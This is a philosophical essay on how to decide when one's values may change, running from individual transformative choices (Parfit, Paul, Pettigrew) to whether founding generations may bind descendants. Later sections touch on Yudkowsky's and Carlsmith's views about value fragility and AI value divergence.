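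In time his ideals do fade. He asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses. Parfit thinks her refusal makes sense. A person is linked to his earlier self by things such as memories, aims and character traits, and if these links become weak enough, we can speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man, and only he could have released her from it.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that this reasoning also undermines the gift. If the older man is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may no longer bind her. A man who stops being a socialist still keeps many of his memories and traits, so perhaps he keeps some right to release her from the promise.

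These objections make it hard to treat a change of ideals as a death. But the young man still has to decide whether to sign, knowing that he may come to regret it.

It also matters whether the older man's values have really changed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still holds his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and calls for a priest when she is dying after a car crash. If the Russian still believes that the peasants should have the land but can't bear to lose it, he is like Bill, and his wife does him a favour by refusing. Her refusal is much harder to defend if he has sincerely changed his mind, as Brenda did.

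### Why the usual rule gives no answer

The philosopher L. A. Paul made choices of this kind a central topic in decision theory with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that Paul has two sorts of change in mind. An experience can teach you what something is like when you couldn't have known beforehand, as your first taste of durian does. It can also change something central about you, such as your values. Having a child often changes people in both ways.

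Under the standard theory, you should choose the option with the highest expected value. If you can't know what being a parent is like, it is hard to assign that outcome a value. Pettigrew treats this as ordinary uncertainty, so if seven in ten people like you come to love being parents, you can give that outcome a probability of 70%. Paul objects that this is inauthentic because you would be letting other people's reactions determine your decision. That seems too harsh, since people can consult their friends' experience and still make up their own minds.

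But even a perfect forecast would leave a second problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman knows exactly how she would feel:

| | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 2 | 5 |
| Her future self, if she has a child | 9 | – |
| Her future self, if she doesn't | – | 6 |

She is certain about everything, but she can't use the theory to choose because it allows only one set of values and she has several.

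### Present values or later ones

If she goes by her present values alone, she should stay childless, since 5 is more than 2. This rule accounts for wishes that are about more than our own future satisfaction. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, notes that a person may want to be married only for as long as he keeps wanting it, but that ideals don't depend on this condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares. The Russian's socialism was such an ideal.

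But the rule works badly for ordinary tastes. In a post on OUPblog, Pettigrew imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns 80. He loves the place now, so by his present values he should pay a good deal for the pass, but he can be fairly sure that he will get little out of it at 80.

Perhaps, then, she should use the values she will hold when she lives with the result. Under this rule she should have the child, since 9 is more than 6. The rule also keeps Pettigrew from buying the pass, but it works poorly for his will. He would like to make an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity working in very poor countries. He expects he may move to the political right as he ages, as many people do, and he abhors the views he might come to hold. He sees no reason to give that future self full control of the decision.

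Bykvist defends a more careful version of the second rule. One of his examples is a man who will wish he were single if he marries, and will wish he were married if he stays single. Suppose that, once married, he would rate his life at −2 and a single life at 0. If he stayed single, he would rate his life at 6 and a married life at 8. Bykvist would compare only how the man would feel about each life while living it, which is −2 for marriage and 6 for staying single, so the man is better off single. His wish to be married does not matter, because he would not have enjoyed being married.

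Another of Bykvist's cases shows why he ignores a person's attitudes to lives she doesn't lead. Someone has a choice between two lives. If she led the first, she would detest it so much that she would rate every life at −20. If she led the second, she would love it so much that she would rate every life at +20. She would be indifferent between the two whichever she led, yet the second is plainly better for her.

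His *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) applies the same rule to what a prudent person should do. But the rule concerns how well a life goes for the person living it, and people also care about other things. The Russian could agree that keeping his estates would make him happier and still want the peasants to have them.

*Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) questions whether future welfare is all that matters to a person's own good. Many very radical changes seem bad for the person who undergoes them. But if only future welfare mattered, a change that left her with entirely different concerns would be good for her as long as her new self did well enough.

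### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew looks for a compromise. He thinks of a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge for now and makes decisions on behalf of the whole group. It should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · Σᵢ αₛᵢ · Uₛᵢ(a)

Here, s is a way her life might go, including how her values would develop, and P(s | a) is how likely her present self thinks s is if she chooses a. Uₛᵢ(a) is how good her self at time i would consider the result. The weights αₛᵢ determine how much each self counts, and for each s they add up to 1.

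He averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. All beliefs aim at the truth, so a later self can't complain if the present one uses the best evidence it has. But the later self could complain if its own values were ignored.

In the parenthood example, suppose the woman gives no weight to her past selves, a weight of α to her present self and the remaining 1 − α to her future self. The scores are then

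- parenthood: 2α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 7α
- childlessness: 5α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − α

The options tie at 5.5 when α is one half. She should stay childless if her present self has more than half the weight, and have the child if it has less.

The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes them. It doesn't even require her to count all her selves equally, because she might then feel alienated from her own decisions. But he describes several considerations she could use, most of which develop Parfit's idea that we should care more about selves we are more strongly linked to. She might give more weight to selves who share her memories and beliefs, or her values.

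Giving more weight to selves with similar values would protect the charity from Pettigrew's future politics, but he admits on OUPblog that it also makes people parochial. Someone who always discounts the selves least like her will rarely choose anything that could change her much, even when she considers other ways of life reasonable.

Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her school friends to practise. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became devoted to physics. Now a band and a university have offered her a place. Her past hard work helped her win the university place, and Pettigrew thinks she may owe it to the selves who did that work to give their preferences some weight. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach her and hoped she would go to university.

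One difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hopes, while Blandine gave up hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never changed their minds either, because they ceased to exist with their values intact. But this reply treats a change of mind as something like a death, which caused trouble in the Russian's case. If Blandine is a single person who changed her mind, she can release herself from her old ambition.

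### Putting two selves on one scale

An average makes sense only if the numbers are on the same scale. Averaging London's temperature in Celsius with New York's in Fahrenheit would give a meaningless result. Likewise, a future parent's rating of 9 has to be comparable with the present self's 2, even though the two selves have different values.

Suppose we subtract 3 from every score the future parent gives. Her preferences stay the same, but her 9 for parenthood becomes a 6. With equal weights, parenthood now scores 4 and childlessness still scores 5.5, so they no longer tie. On an ordinary committee, lowering all of one member's scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers every option equally. But the future parent is on this committee only if the woman has a child, so the change lowers only parenthood's score. The selves' scores therefore need a shared zero as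 well as a shared unit.

One proposal is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the score of everything else, so a lemon ice cream seems to become more valuable to him just because he has imagined something worse.

The woman could instead look for something that parenthood won't affect, such as her liking for ice cream. But any outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also includes the rest of her life, which she will value differently as a parent. At most, the difference in value between eating chocolate and eating vanilla stays the same, which would give her present and future selves a shared unit for measuring value but no shared zero point.

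Pettigrew proposes comparing changes in a person's attitudes with the gaps she sees between outcomes. A new mother might say that her liking for parenthood has grown by as much as the gap she used to see between a job she loved and one that bored her. Two suitable comparisons fix both the zero and the unit. This sounds workable in hindsight, but a woman deciding whether to become a mother hasn't changed yet, so she must guess what her future self would say.

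A further problem is that Pettigrew measures each self's values by the risks it would take. If someone would be equally happy with outcome C for certain or with a 75% chance of her best outcome and a 25% chance of her worst, then C lies three quarters of the way up her scale. Randell objects that risk is part of what makes some experiences worth having. A mountaineer doesn't want the same climb with the danger removed, and a new teacher may later be proud that she could have become cynical and didn't. Pettigrew's method assumes that a risk matters only for what it might lead to, so it could get these choices wrong.

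The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. At every stage he rates being her parent at 2 on average and not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. But suppose he comes to value whichever temperament he thinks she has and to dislike the other. Some of his future selves will guess wrong, so they will be pleased with the temperament they think she has but would dislike her real one. If he describes the outcomes by Sophie's real temperament and counts his selves equally, adoption scores 0 and he should no longer adopt. His answer is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves would care about.

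### Aspiring to new values

People sometimes want their values to change. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a class to learn to appreciate classical music. Such a student doesn't love the music yet, so she can't fully explain why it is worth the effort. She only dimly senses that there is something good in it, and she hopes to understand that better as she goes on. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person has yet to grasp.

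The student regards her present boredom as a failing she is working to overcome, but an average would give it some weight against her later pleasure. Callard's account makes sense of her attitude, and it shows that someone can defer to her later values without simply giving way to whoever she happens to become. The account is a better fit for parents who gradually learn to care for a child than for people who wake up with different values after taking a drug.

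The widows in the valley who asked for the grief drug wanted to stop hurting. They weren't trying to become people who saw no point in mourning, so their descendants didn't fulfil their aspirations. Parents who raise their children to be fairer than they are themselves come closer to having such an aspiration, because they would see the children's new values as a success.

But an aspirant can be mistaken. A recruit to a cult may also have a dim sense of something wonderful that he will understand later, and once he is a full member, he may say he was right.

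### From selves to generations

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his argument, Pettigrew notes that whole societies face the same problem when they try to shape the far future. If we treat each generation as a self, we can see what a weighted average would imply for a society.

If the present generation and N later ones all have equal weight, the present one's share is

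1 / (N + 1)

The first generation has a fifth of the weight if four generations follow it, and 1% if 99 do. If there is no last generation, its share shrinks towards zero.

Alternatively, each generation could count for only a fraction δ of the one before, where δ is less than 1. The weights are then in the proportions 1, δ, δ² and so on without end. These add up to 1 / (1 − δ), so the present generation's share is

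1 − δ

If δ is 0.9, it keeps 10% of the weight however long the future lasts.

Suppose the valley's founders have the same scores as the woman in the earlier example, rating a calm valley at 2 and a mourning one at 5. Each later generation would rate a calm valley at 9 if it grew up in one, and a mourning valley at 6 if it grew up there instead. The founders again need half the weight for a tie. With equal weights, they tie if one generation succeeds them and lose if more do. With shrinking weights, they win only if δ is below one half. The tenth generation after them would then count for less than a thousandth as much as they do, which is hard to justify to that generation.

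The founders have more influence if they care more. Suppose they rate the calm valley at −200, which leaves them 205 units worse off than keeping the year of mourning. Each later generation still gains only 3 units from calm. With equal weights, outweighing the founders takes 69 generations of successors, or more than 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. With shrinking weights and a δ of 0.98, successors would never outweigh the founders, even though the founders hold only 2% of the total weight. So a small share of the weight can be decisive if nobody later cares nearly as much, but this also gives every generation a motive to exaggerate how much it cares.

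### Rewarding the easily pleased

A weighted average has a worse flaw when the choice shapes the values of the people whose ratings are averaged. The founders could give their descendants a drug that makes them delighted with whatever they have. Suppose the founders rate this future at −10 and their only successors would rate it at 30. With equal weights it scores 10, well above the 5.5 that both other options score. The drug doesn't have to improve anything else in the valley. If the founders hated the idea even more, a stronger dose could offset their lower rating by raising their descendants' rating.

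A rule that counts only later values has the same flaw, but worse, because the founders' objection wouldn't count at all. Harman's argument that people will often be glad of a bad choice applies especially when someone has chosen those people because they would be glad.

A maximum score would help. With a limit of 10, the drugged future would win only if the founders themselves rated it above 1. But someone would have to explain why a drugged person's delight stops at 10 when it seems to grow with the dose, and picking the limit because it gives the right answer would be cheating.

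Averaging also discourages people from becoming harder to please. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then think the book wasn't good enough, but she would also regret not writing it. Similarly, teaching children to notice injustice might lower a society's score, because they would be less satisfied with their society than children who had learned to put up with things, but most of us would still want them to notice.

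A natural response is to leave some of the satisfaction out of the count. Bykvist assumes that the preferences in his examples are rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude delight that comes from a drug. But excluding satisfaction this way requires a test for which changes of value are legitimate, and averaging everyone's scores can't provide one.

### Where the comparison with a single life fails

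The philosopher William MacAskill has compared humanity to an imprudent teenager with most of its life ahead of it. An essay in The Philosopher replies that treating humanity's future as one person's life is "only an allegory, not an argument". The comparison does fail in several ways that affect the weights.

A woman who gives up some of what she now values to become a contented parent bears the loss and gets the benefit herself. But the founders who accept a future they hate gain nothing when the fifth generation enjoys it. Their descendants can't compensate them, and they can't look back and decide it was worth it. Likewise, a generation that goes without for the sake of the founders' ideals gets no share in the founders' satisfaction.

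Separate people also have claims against each other that the selves of one person may not have. We usually let someone risk her own happiness for a career, but we don't let her risk her neighbour's. If generations are more like neighbours, a high average isn't enough to justify what one of them does to another. (The choice may also decide which people will exist, which is the non-identity problem.)

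The lack of shared memory makes the numbers less trustworthy. A mother can remember, if imperfectly, how she felt before she had her child, and Pettigrew's common scale relies on such comparisons. By the fifth generation, nobody alive in the valley can compare the two ways of life from memory. Letters and diaries might help, but a reader who has never grieved for long would have to guess how much a founder's −200 meant.

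## Whether present values have a claim on the future

Weighting the generations' ratings gives the founders some say in the decision, but it assumes that their ratings should count. The fifth generation might say that the founders' values governed the founders' own lives, which is all the founders were ever entitled to.

If the founders have a claim, it could be strong or weak. Suppose the valley is deciding whether to allow the stronger dose, which would benefit later people by 10 units, and the founders' objection is worth 4. If the objection is one reason among others, the valley should allow the dose, but not if the benefit were only 3. If the objection is a veto, the valley should reject the dose however large the benefit. If the objection is a tie-breaker, it matters only when everything else balances exactly, which almost never happens.

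### Value as something fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise them. He would be happy with a strange future, such as a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he expects a future without human values to be dull, and he thinks losing a single value could make it so.

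A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of love, but didn't care whether the feeling was about anyone, could have it without meeting anyone to love. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

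Yudkowsky argues that intelligent beings would not necessarily get bored. Most efficient minds would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. He attributes the human desire for novelty for its own sake to an accident of evolution. He also thinks that people who say they would welcome any future at all are picturing conscious beings with varied and enjoyable lives, and so are relying on human values without noticing.

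The harm from losing one part of a good future depends on how the parts combine. Suppose people can divide 90 units of effort between friendship, pleasure and discovery, and the value of the result is the product of the three amounts. An even split gives 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000. A mind that cares about friendship and pleasure but not discovery would choose 45, 45 and 0, which scores zero. But if the value is the sum of the three square roots, the even split scores 16.4 and the other scores 13.4, a loss of only 18%. Yudkowsky's examples all resemble the case where the amounts are multiplied. He allows that not every loss would be fatal, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* cites Katja Grace's point that the examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference.

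Carlsmith also explains why power might make the problem worse. Two similar sets of values mostly agree about familiar options, but a very powerful mind searches far beyond those, and the best option it finds by one set may be worthless by the other. In the example, suppose habit and other people force the mind to leave 10 units for discovery. It then splits the other 80 evenly, and the result is worth 40 × 40 × 10 = 16,000, or 59% of the maximum.

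No single mind arranges everything in the valley. Its people still have friends and can still learn new things, so the loss of mourning may take away one good thing without making the others worthless. If Yudkowsky is right, present people have something close to a veto over the loss of consciousness or of all variety, but it doesn't follow that they have one over the end of funerals.

### Keeping what already exists

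The founders could also make a more modest argument. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. She can also value it for its special relation to her. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything.

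Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The founders could say the same about anyone who abolishes their assembly because a ballot makes slightly better decisions. However, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias toward keeping existing valuable things as "non-absolute", so a much better replacement could still justify the loss.

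Someone who thinks we should always bring about the best results can accept many of these verdicts. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) points out that such a person can count a thing's history as part of its value. The assembly in which the founders settled their first quarrel has a history that no new ballot could have, so replacing it with a ballot may not be an improvement.

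Nebel objects to Cohen's principle on the grounds that we have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Restoration is another problem for the principle. Suppose that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, began hosting children's parties and releasing Christian rock, and could still change back. If the new college had some value of its own, the principle would give people a reason to preserve it in its new form, but no reason to restore the old one.

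The founders have the same difficulty. Cohen gives them a reason to keep their assembly while it still meets, but he also gives the fifth generation a reason to keep the valley calm once it has become so. His principle slows change in every generation, but it doesn't favour the founders' values over anybody else's.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose version Nebel also discusses, bases the reason to preserve things on attachment. We have reason to preserve valuable things we value, and we can't yet be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist. This explains the founders' loyalty to the assembly well. But Scheffler doesn't think everyone has to care about every valuable thing, so a grandchild who never cared for the assembly needn't share that loyalty.

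Both principles protect only things that are worth valuing, so neither supports a slaveholder's attachment to the customs of his plantation. Anyone applying them to the valley must first decide whether a year of mourning is valuable, and the founders and their descendants disagree about that.

### Projects that need successors

Another of Scheffler's arguments concerns what present people lose if nobody comes after them. By the "afterlife" he means the people who live on after we die. As Hiller (2023) explains in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, Scheffler draws on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have babies and lose interest in many of life's normal activities. Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will die before long and no world leader treats this as an emergency, yet we would regard the end of all births as a catastrophe. He concludes that the arrival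 of people we'll never know matters more to us than our own survival.

Hiller thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, because everyone alive in the novel will die and nobody will succeed them. He compares them to a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because she would die. If she loses the apples first, the value of her supplies falls by 10, and if she then loses the oranges, it falls by 100. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, since the figures would be reversed if she had lost the oranges first. Perhaps we likewise need either a long future for ourselves or successors, and the novel's characters have neither.

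He adds that some of the trouble in the novel comes from selfishness, as people hoard goods for an old age in which nobody younger will look after them. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that people would have to despair. She argues that we could still find value in our lives even if we learned that no one would live after us.

The founders need only claim that some of what they do now depends on people who will carry it on, not that successors matter more than survival. A founder might spend her evenings writing a book about the valley's dead, to be read aloud every year. Nobody will read it if the valley dies out, or if the valley flourishes but its people see no point in remembering the dead. Scheffler's case is about having no successors at all, but the same reasoning gives the founder grounds to hope for successors who share some of her values.

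That hope gives her a stake in what her grandchildren come to care about, but not a right to decide it, just as a mother with strong hopes for her son's marriage has no right to choose his wife. Much of her work can also be useful to people who don't share her values. If she also dug an irrigation ditch, people will be glad of it whatever they think of funerals.

### Caring less about remote lives

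Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, defends present concerns in a different way, by arguing against the view that we should nearly always do whatever has the best expected effects on the very distant future. The usual argument for that view is that even a one-in-a-billion chance of helping 10²⁴ future people helps 10¹⁵ people in expectation, which seems to outweigh any good we could do now. Riedener replies that we have less reason to care about those people than about our contemporaries.

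He doesn't think people's interests matter less simply because they lie further in the future. If each year of delay reduced their importance by 0.01%, our interests would be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people in a million years. Suppose also that the whole universe froze tonight for a thousand years and then carried on without anyone noticing. You would have no less reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Our closer ties to people alive today aren't enough to justify giving their interests more weight either, because we should also care a good deal about strangers.

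Riedener assumes that a good life consists at least partly in objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that people in the very distant future will have forms of these goods that we can't imagine. Given these assumptions, he offers two reasons for caring less about those people.

One consideration is authenticity. Leah teaches Zen, but she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. Something is wrong with devoting her life to a value she can't appreciate. Riedener thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves to "schmusic", an imagined future art in which people who can sense magnetic fields enjoy the movement of magnets. Our actual position would be worse, because we don't know what the future's arts will be.

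The other reason is meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, with great care. Imani's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's character and efforts. The effects of anything we do for people in a million years will depend on so many accidents that we would be more like Egan than Djamila.

One could object that future people will still have art and friendship in some form, and that we can care about those. Riedener compares this to someone who dislikes Schönberg's music but promotes it because she loves Frida Kahlo's paintings and both are art. That does sound inauthentic. His argument is less convincing for pain, because we understand pain well enough to want to spare anyone from it. He accepts that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care authentically about pleasure in the distant future.

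Riedener's view gives a founder grounds for looking after her own sick neighbours before distant strangers, but not for governing those strangers. He counts people in the next couple of hundred years as contemporaries, which would include the fifth generation. But he ties our reasons to promote a life to how well we can appreciate it, so a founder who sees nothing good in a life without mourning might have less reason to promote it. If remote people matter less to her, she also has less reason to save them from a life she dislikes.

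He thinks we should probably do much more for the distant future than we do, and he doesn't think the needs of people alive now always take priority. But he objects to the view that those needs should only break ties. Someone who lived by that view would have to regard almost everything she loves as insignificant.

### Fear of descendants as prejudice

Hanson thinks people who fear the values of the future are mostly afraid of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he starts from three assumptions: culture can shape humans in very different ways, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and technology and the economy will soon change more than fifty times faster. He concludes that our descendants will probably have very different values, with or without AI. He also thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what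 was coming, and that their ignorance contributed a good deal to progress.

In the debate Lantz recounts, Katja suggests that people have kept some core values through these changes, such as experiencing happiness. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

Hanson sees no good reason to fear AIs more than future humans. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes some of the fear to prejudice against metal minds. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that human-level AIs will be our descendants, not invading aliens, and that natural selection doesn't favour fighting one's descendants because they are strange. But natural selection doesn't favour contraception either, and few people consider that a reason to give it up. Calling AIs descendants also doesn't settle whether they will treat us well.

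Part of Hanson's case is that AIs will be more like us than people fear, because their makers will fit them into human roles and the law will restrain them. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since an AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power. Carlsmith adds that it isn't prejudice to fear a likely murderer.

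The other part of Hanson's argument, which Carlsmith takes more seriously, is that future humans will be less like us than people expect. If even without AI our descendants would make a world that we would find worthless after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson meant this premise to make the founders less anxious to intervene, but it can make them more anxious.

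### Control by whom

If the future needs steering, people have to agree on who should steer it, and Yudkowsky's argument makes agreement harder. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips is the stock example of an AI with worthless goals. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether most humans, given the same power, would be just as bad as such an AI by each other's standards. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with happy lives in a simulation. Yudkowsky uses these same futures to show how value can be lost.

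Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track. In everyday life, the theories all imply that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. If we follow them further, one leads to a universe of drugged rats and another to people singing hymns in vast jewelled cubes. Selfish people's goals diverge sooner, because Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves.

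If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, a person can't trust even her own future self. She might read a book or fall in love, and her values would be slightly different from then on. To be safe, she would have to take over the world immediately. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this absurd conclusion to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the assumptions lead to it unless something limits them.

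People might avoid the conclusion if their values would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another response is to question whether anyone should have the power to remake the world. Humans have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals keep any one of them from doing so. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share our values, yet few of us think this makes our lives worse.

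Dividing power wouldn't be enough by itself. As Carlsmith says, a world of rival AIs that want staples and thumbtacks may be little better than one with a single AI that wants paperclips. People who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, but not all of it. In the valley, that arrangement would suit a founder who wants a village where people still mourn, but not one who wants the whole valley to mourn forever.

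### What earlier people would have fixed in place

Even a limited power to shape the future, such as the power to stop people from living in digital pods, is open to the charge of paternalism. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* supports this charge with the example of people in the 19th century. If they could have decided what our world would be like, they might have fixed in place their gender roles, colonial hierarchies and attitudes to animals. We would find the result suffocating, and we have little reason to think we are wiser than they were.

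The 19th-century example is a good argument against giving present values a veto over everything, but a weaker one against giving them any weight. The 19th century also had abolitionists, and if they had found a way to make slavery permanently impossible, few of us would resent it. Some of what people then wanted to preserve was worth preserving, and they could have been right to try.

Influencing who will exist also differs from controlling people who already exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who would want only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you haven't brainwashed Sally. Likewise, a founder who refuses the drug, and so ends up with different grandchildren, hasn't overruled anyone. But if she leaves behind a law against the drug and officers to enforce it, the officers will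 be overruling living people.

The essay on meddling recommends that we act like gardeners, who create space for growth, rather than architects, who fix the structure. Although this advice is attractive, a gardener still has to decide what counts as a weed. If the founders see the grief drug as one, they can't use the metaphor to decide whether to pull it up.

Carlsmith thinks that when we look back at the ancient Greeks, a better first test is whether they would be glad, after reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. Many people instead ask whether we are glad that the Greeks didn't make our values more Greek, which he thinks is the wrong test. We are glad, but our gladness is as weak a guide here as the fifth generation's. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had steered the future away from their values.

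### The reversal test

Founders who resist every change may simply be used to what they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One study it cites asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

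Not every preference of this kind is a mistake. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. Scheffler could say the same about the founders and their assembly.

Bostrom and Ord suggest testing for real bias by reversing the proposed change. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *The reversal test*, someone who thinks that changing a quantity would be bad overall should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why both changes would be bad. LessWrong's entry, *Reversal test*, quotes the reasoning that a quantity that could take many values has few local optima, so it would be surprising if its present value happened to be one. The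 test doesn't prove that keeping things as they are is wrong, because there may be a good explanation.

Suppose a founder thinks six months of mourning would be too short and eighteen too long. She needs to explain why twelve is about right. She might say that in a full year a widow goes through every season and every anniversary once without her husband. That seems reasonable, but someone raised with eighteen months of mourning could probably give a reasonable answer too.

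The test works less well when the change is to people's most basic values. Imagine that a founder gives loyalty to the dead a weight of 12, and that she scores a future whose people give it a weight of w at

−(w − 12)²

Futures with weights of 11 and 13 both score −1, while a future with her own weight of 12 scores 0. She finds no improvement in either direction, but only because she judges by her own weight. Whether she is biased depends on what the 12 represents. If it is her estimate of how much loyalty really matters, she would be very lucky to have it exactly right, and she should expect some change to be an improvement. If it only describes how much she cares about loyalty, there is no correct weight to compare it with.

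### If there are moral truths to find

Carlsmith raises the same issue with the Greeks. On one traditional view, we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he would come to agree. Preventing its abolition would then have been a mistake by his own standards, so he would have had good reason to let later people's values differ from his.

Hanson can't rely on this story, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith takes him to be saying both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should follow their example and let our descendants' values go where they will. That looks like a recipe for descendants who would horrify us after reflection too. (Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson thinks.)

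Suppose there are moral truths and people's values tend to move towards them. The founders' values are then an early attempt to get things right. Founders who want to do what is right, and not merely what they now believe is right, should welcome correction. Their opinion still counts as evidence, but it has no special authority.

There could also be moral truths that people's values don't move towards. Drugs, fashion and trade can change what people want whether or not the new values are better. Later generations would then be no more likely to be right than earlier ones, and a society might discover something important and lose it again. In that situation, the founders could best justify protecting whatever helps people notice mistakes. Losing the assembly, where people argued about how to live, might matter more than losing the year of mourning.

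If there are no moral truths of this sort, nothing outside people's values can correct them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at ultimate goals. In that case, the fifth generation can't claim to have discovered that mourning was pointless, nor can the founders claim to know that it wasn't, and each can judge the other only by its own values.

This gives the founders a reason to defend what they care about, since others might not, but it doesn't give them authority over people who care about something else. A founder may also care about those people's freedom. If she does, she can hate the calm valley and still refuse to forbid it, without thinking her descendants are right.

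### Deciding while unsure

The founders don't know whether there are moral truths or whether their own values are close to them. The essay on meddling concludes that the less we know about what future people will want, the less right we have to plan their lives. But predicting what people will want is different from knowing what is worth wanting. The founders could foresee that the fifth generation would want calm and still be unsure whether calm is worth the loss of grief.

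Suppose they think there is a probability p that a life without mourning really is worse. They can enforce mourning, let the drug spread everywhere, or keep some villages free of it so that later people can compare the two ways of life.

| | If mourning matters | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce mourning | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Let the drug spread | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |
| Keep some villages drug-free | 7 | 7 | 7 |

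Enforcing mourning is best only if p is above 0.7, and letting the drug spread is best only if p is below 0.3. In between, the founders should keep both ways of life going. This result depends on giving that option a value of 7. If separate villages were so hard to maintain that the option was worth less than 5, it would never be the best choice. The table also assumes that the founders can measure the stakes under two rival moral views in the same units, which is as hard as putting two selves on one scale.

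In this example, uncertainty is a reason not to treat the founders' objection as a veto, because they would have to be fairly sure they were right before enforcing it. It is also a reason to give the objection more weight than a tie-breaker, because even a modest chance that they are right can justify some sacrifice.

The balance changes if the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a new treatment would bring later people a benefit of 10 but has a 5% chance of destroying something without which their lives would be worth nothing, a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so an ordinary reason is enough to block the treatment unless the benefit exceeds 50. Figures like these could be realistic if the treatment might end conscious experience. If the treatment would end funerals, the founders would have to explain why losing funerals would be such a large loss.

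## Reflection and fair process as tests of value change

The founders will reject improvements as well as losses if they treat their own values as final, and they will reject nothing if they accept whatever their descendants approve of. To avoid both results, they could ask what people would endorse if they knew more and reflected well, or they could judge how people came to hold the new values rather than the values themselves.

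### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known version of the reflective test. Yudkowsky meant it as a goal for an extremely powerful AI, but the founders could use the same idea to judge a change in the valley.

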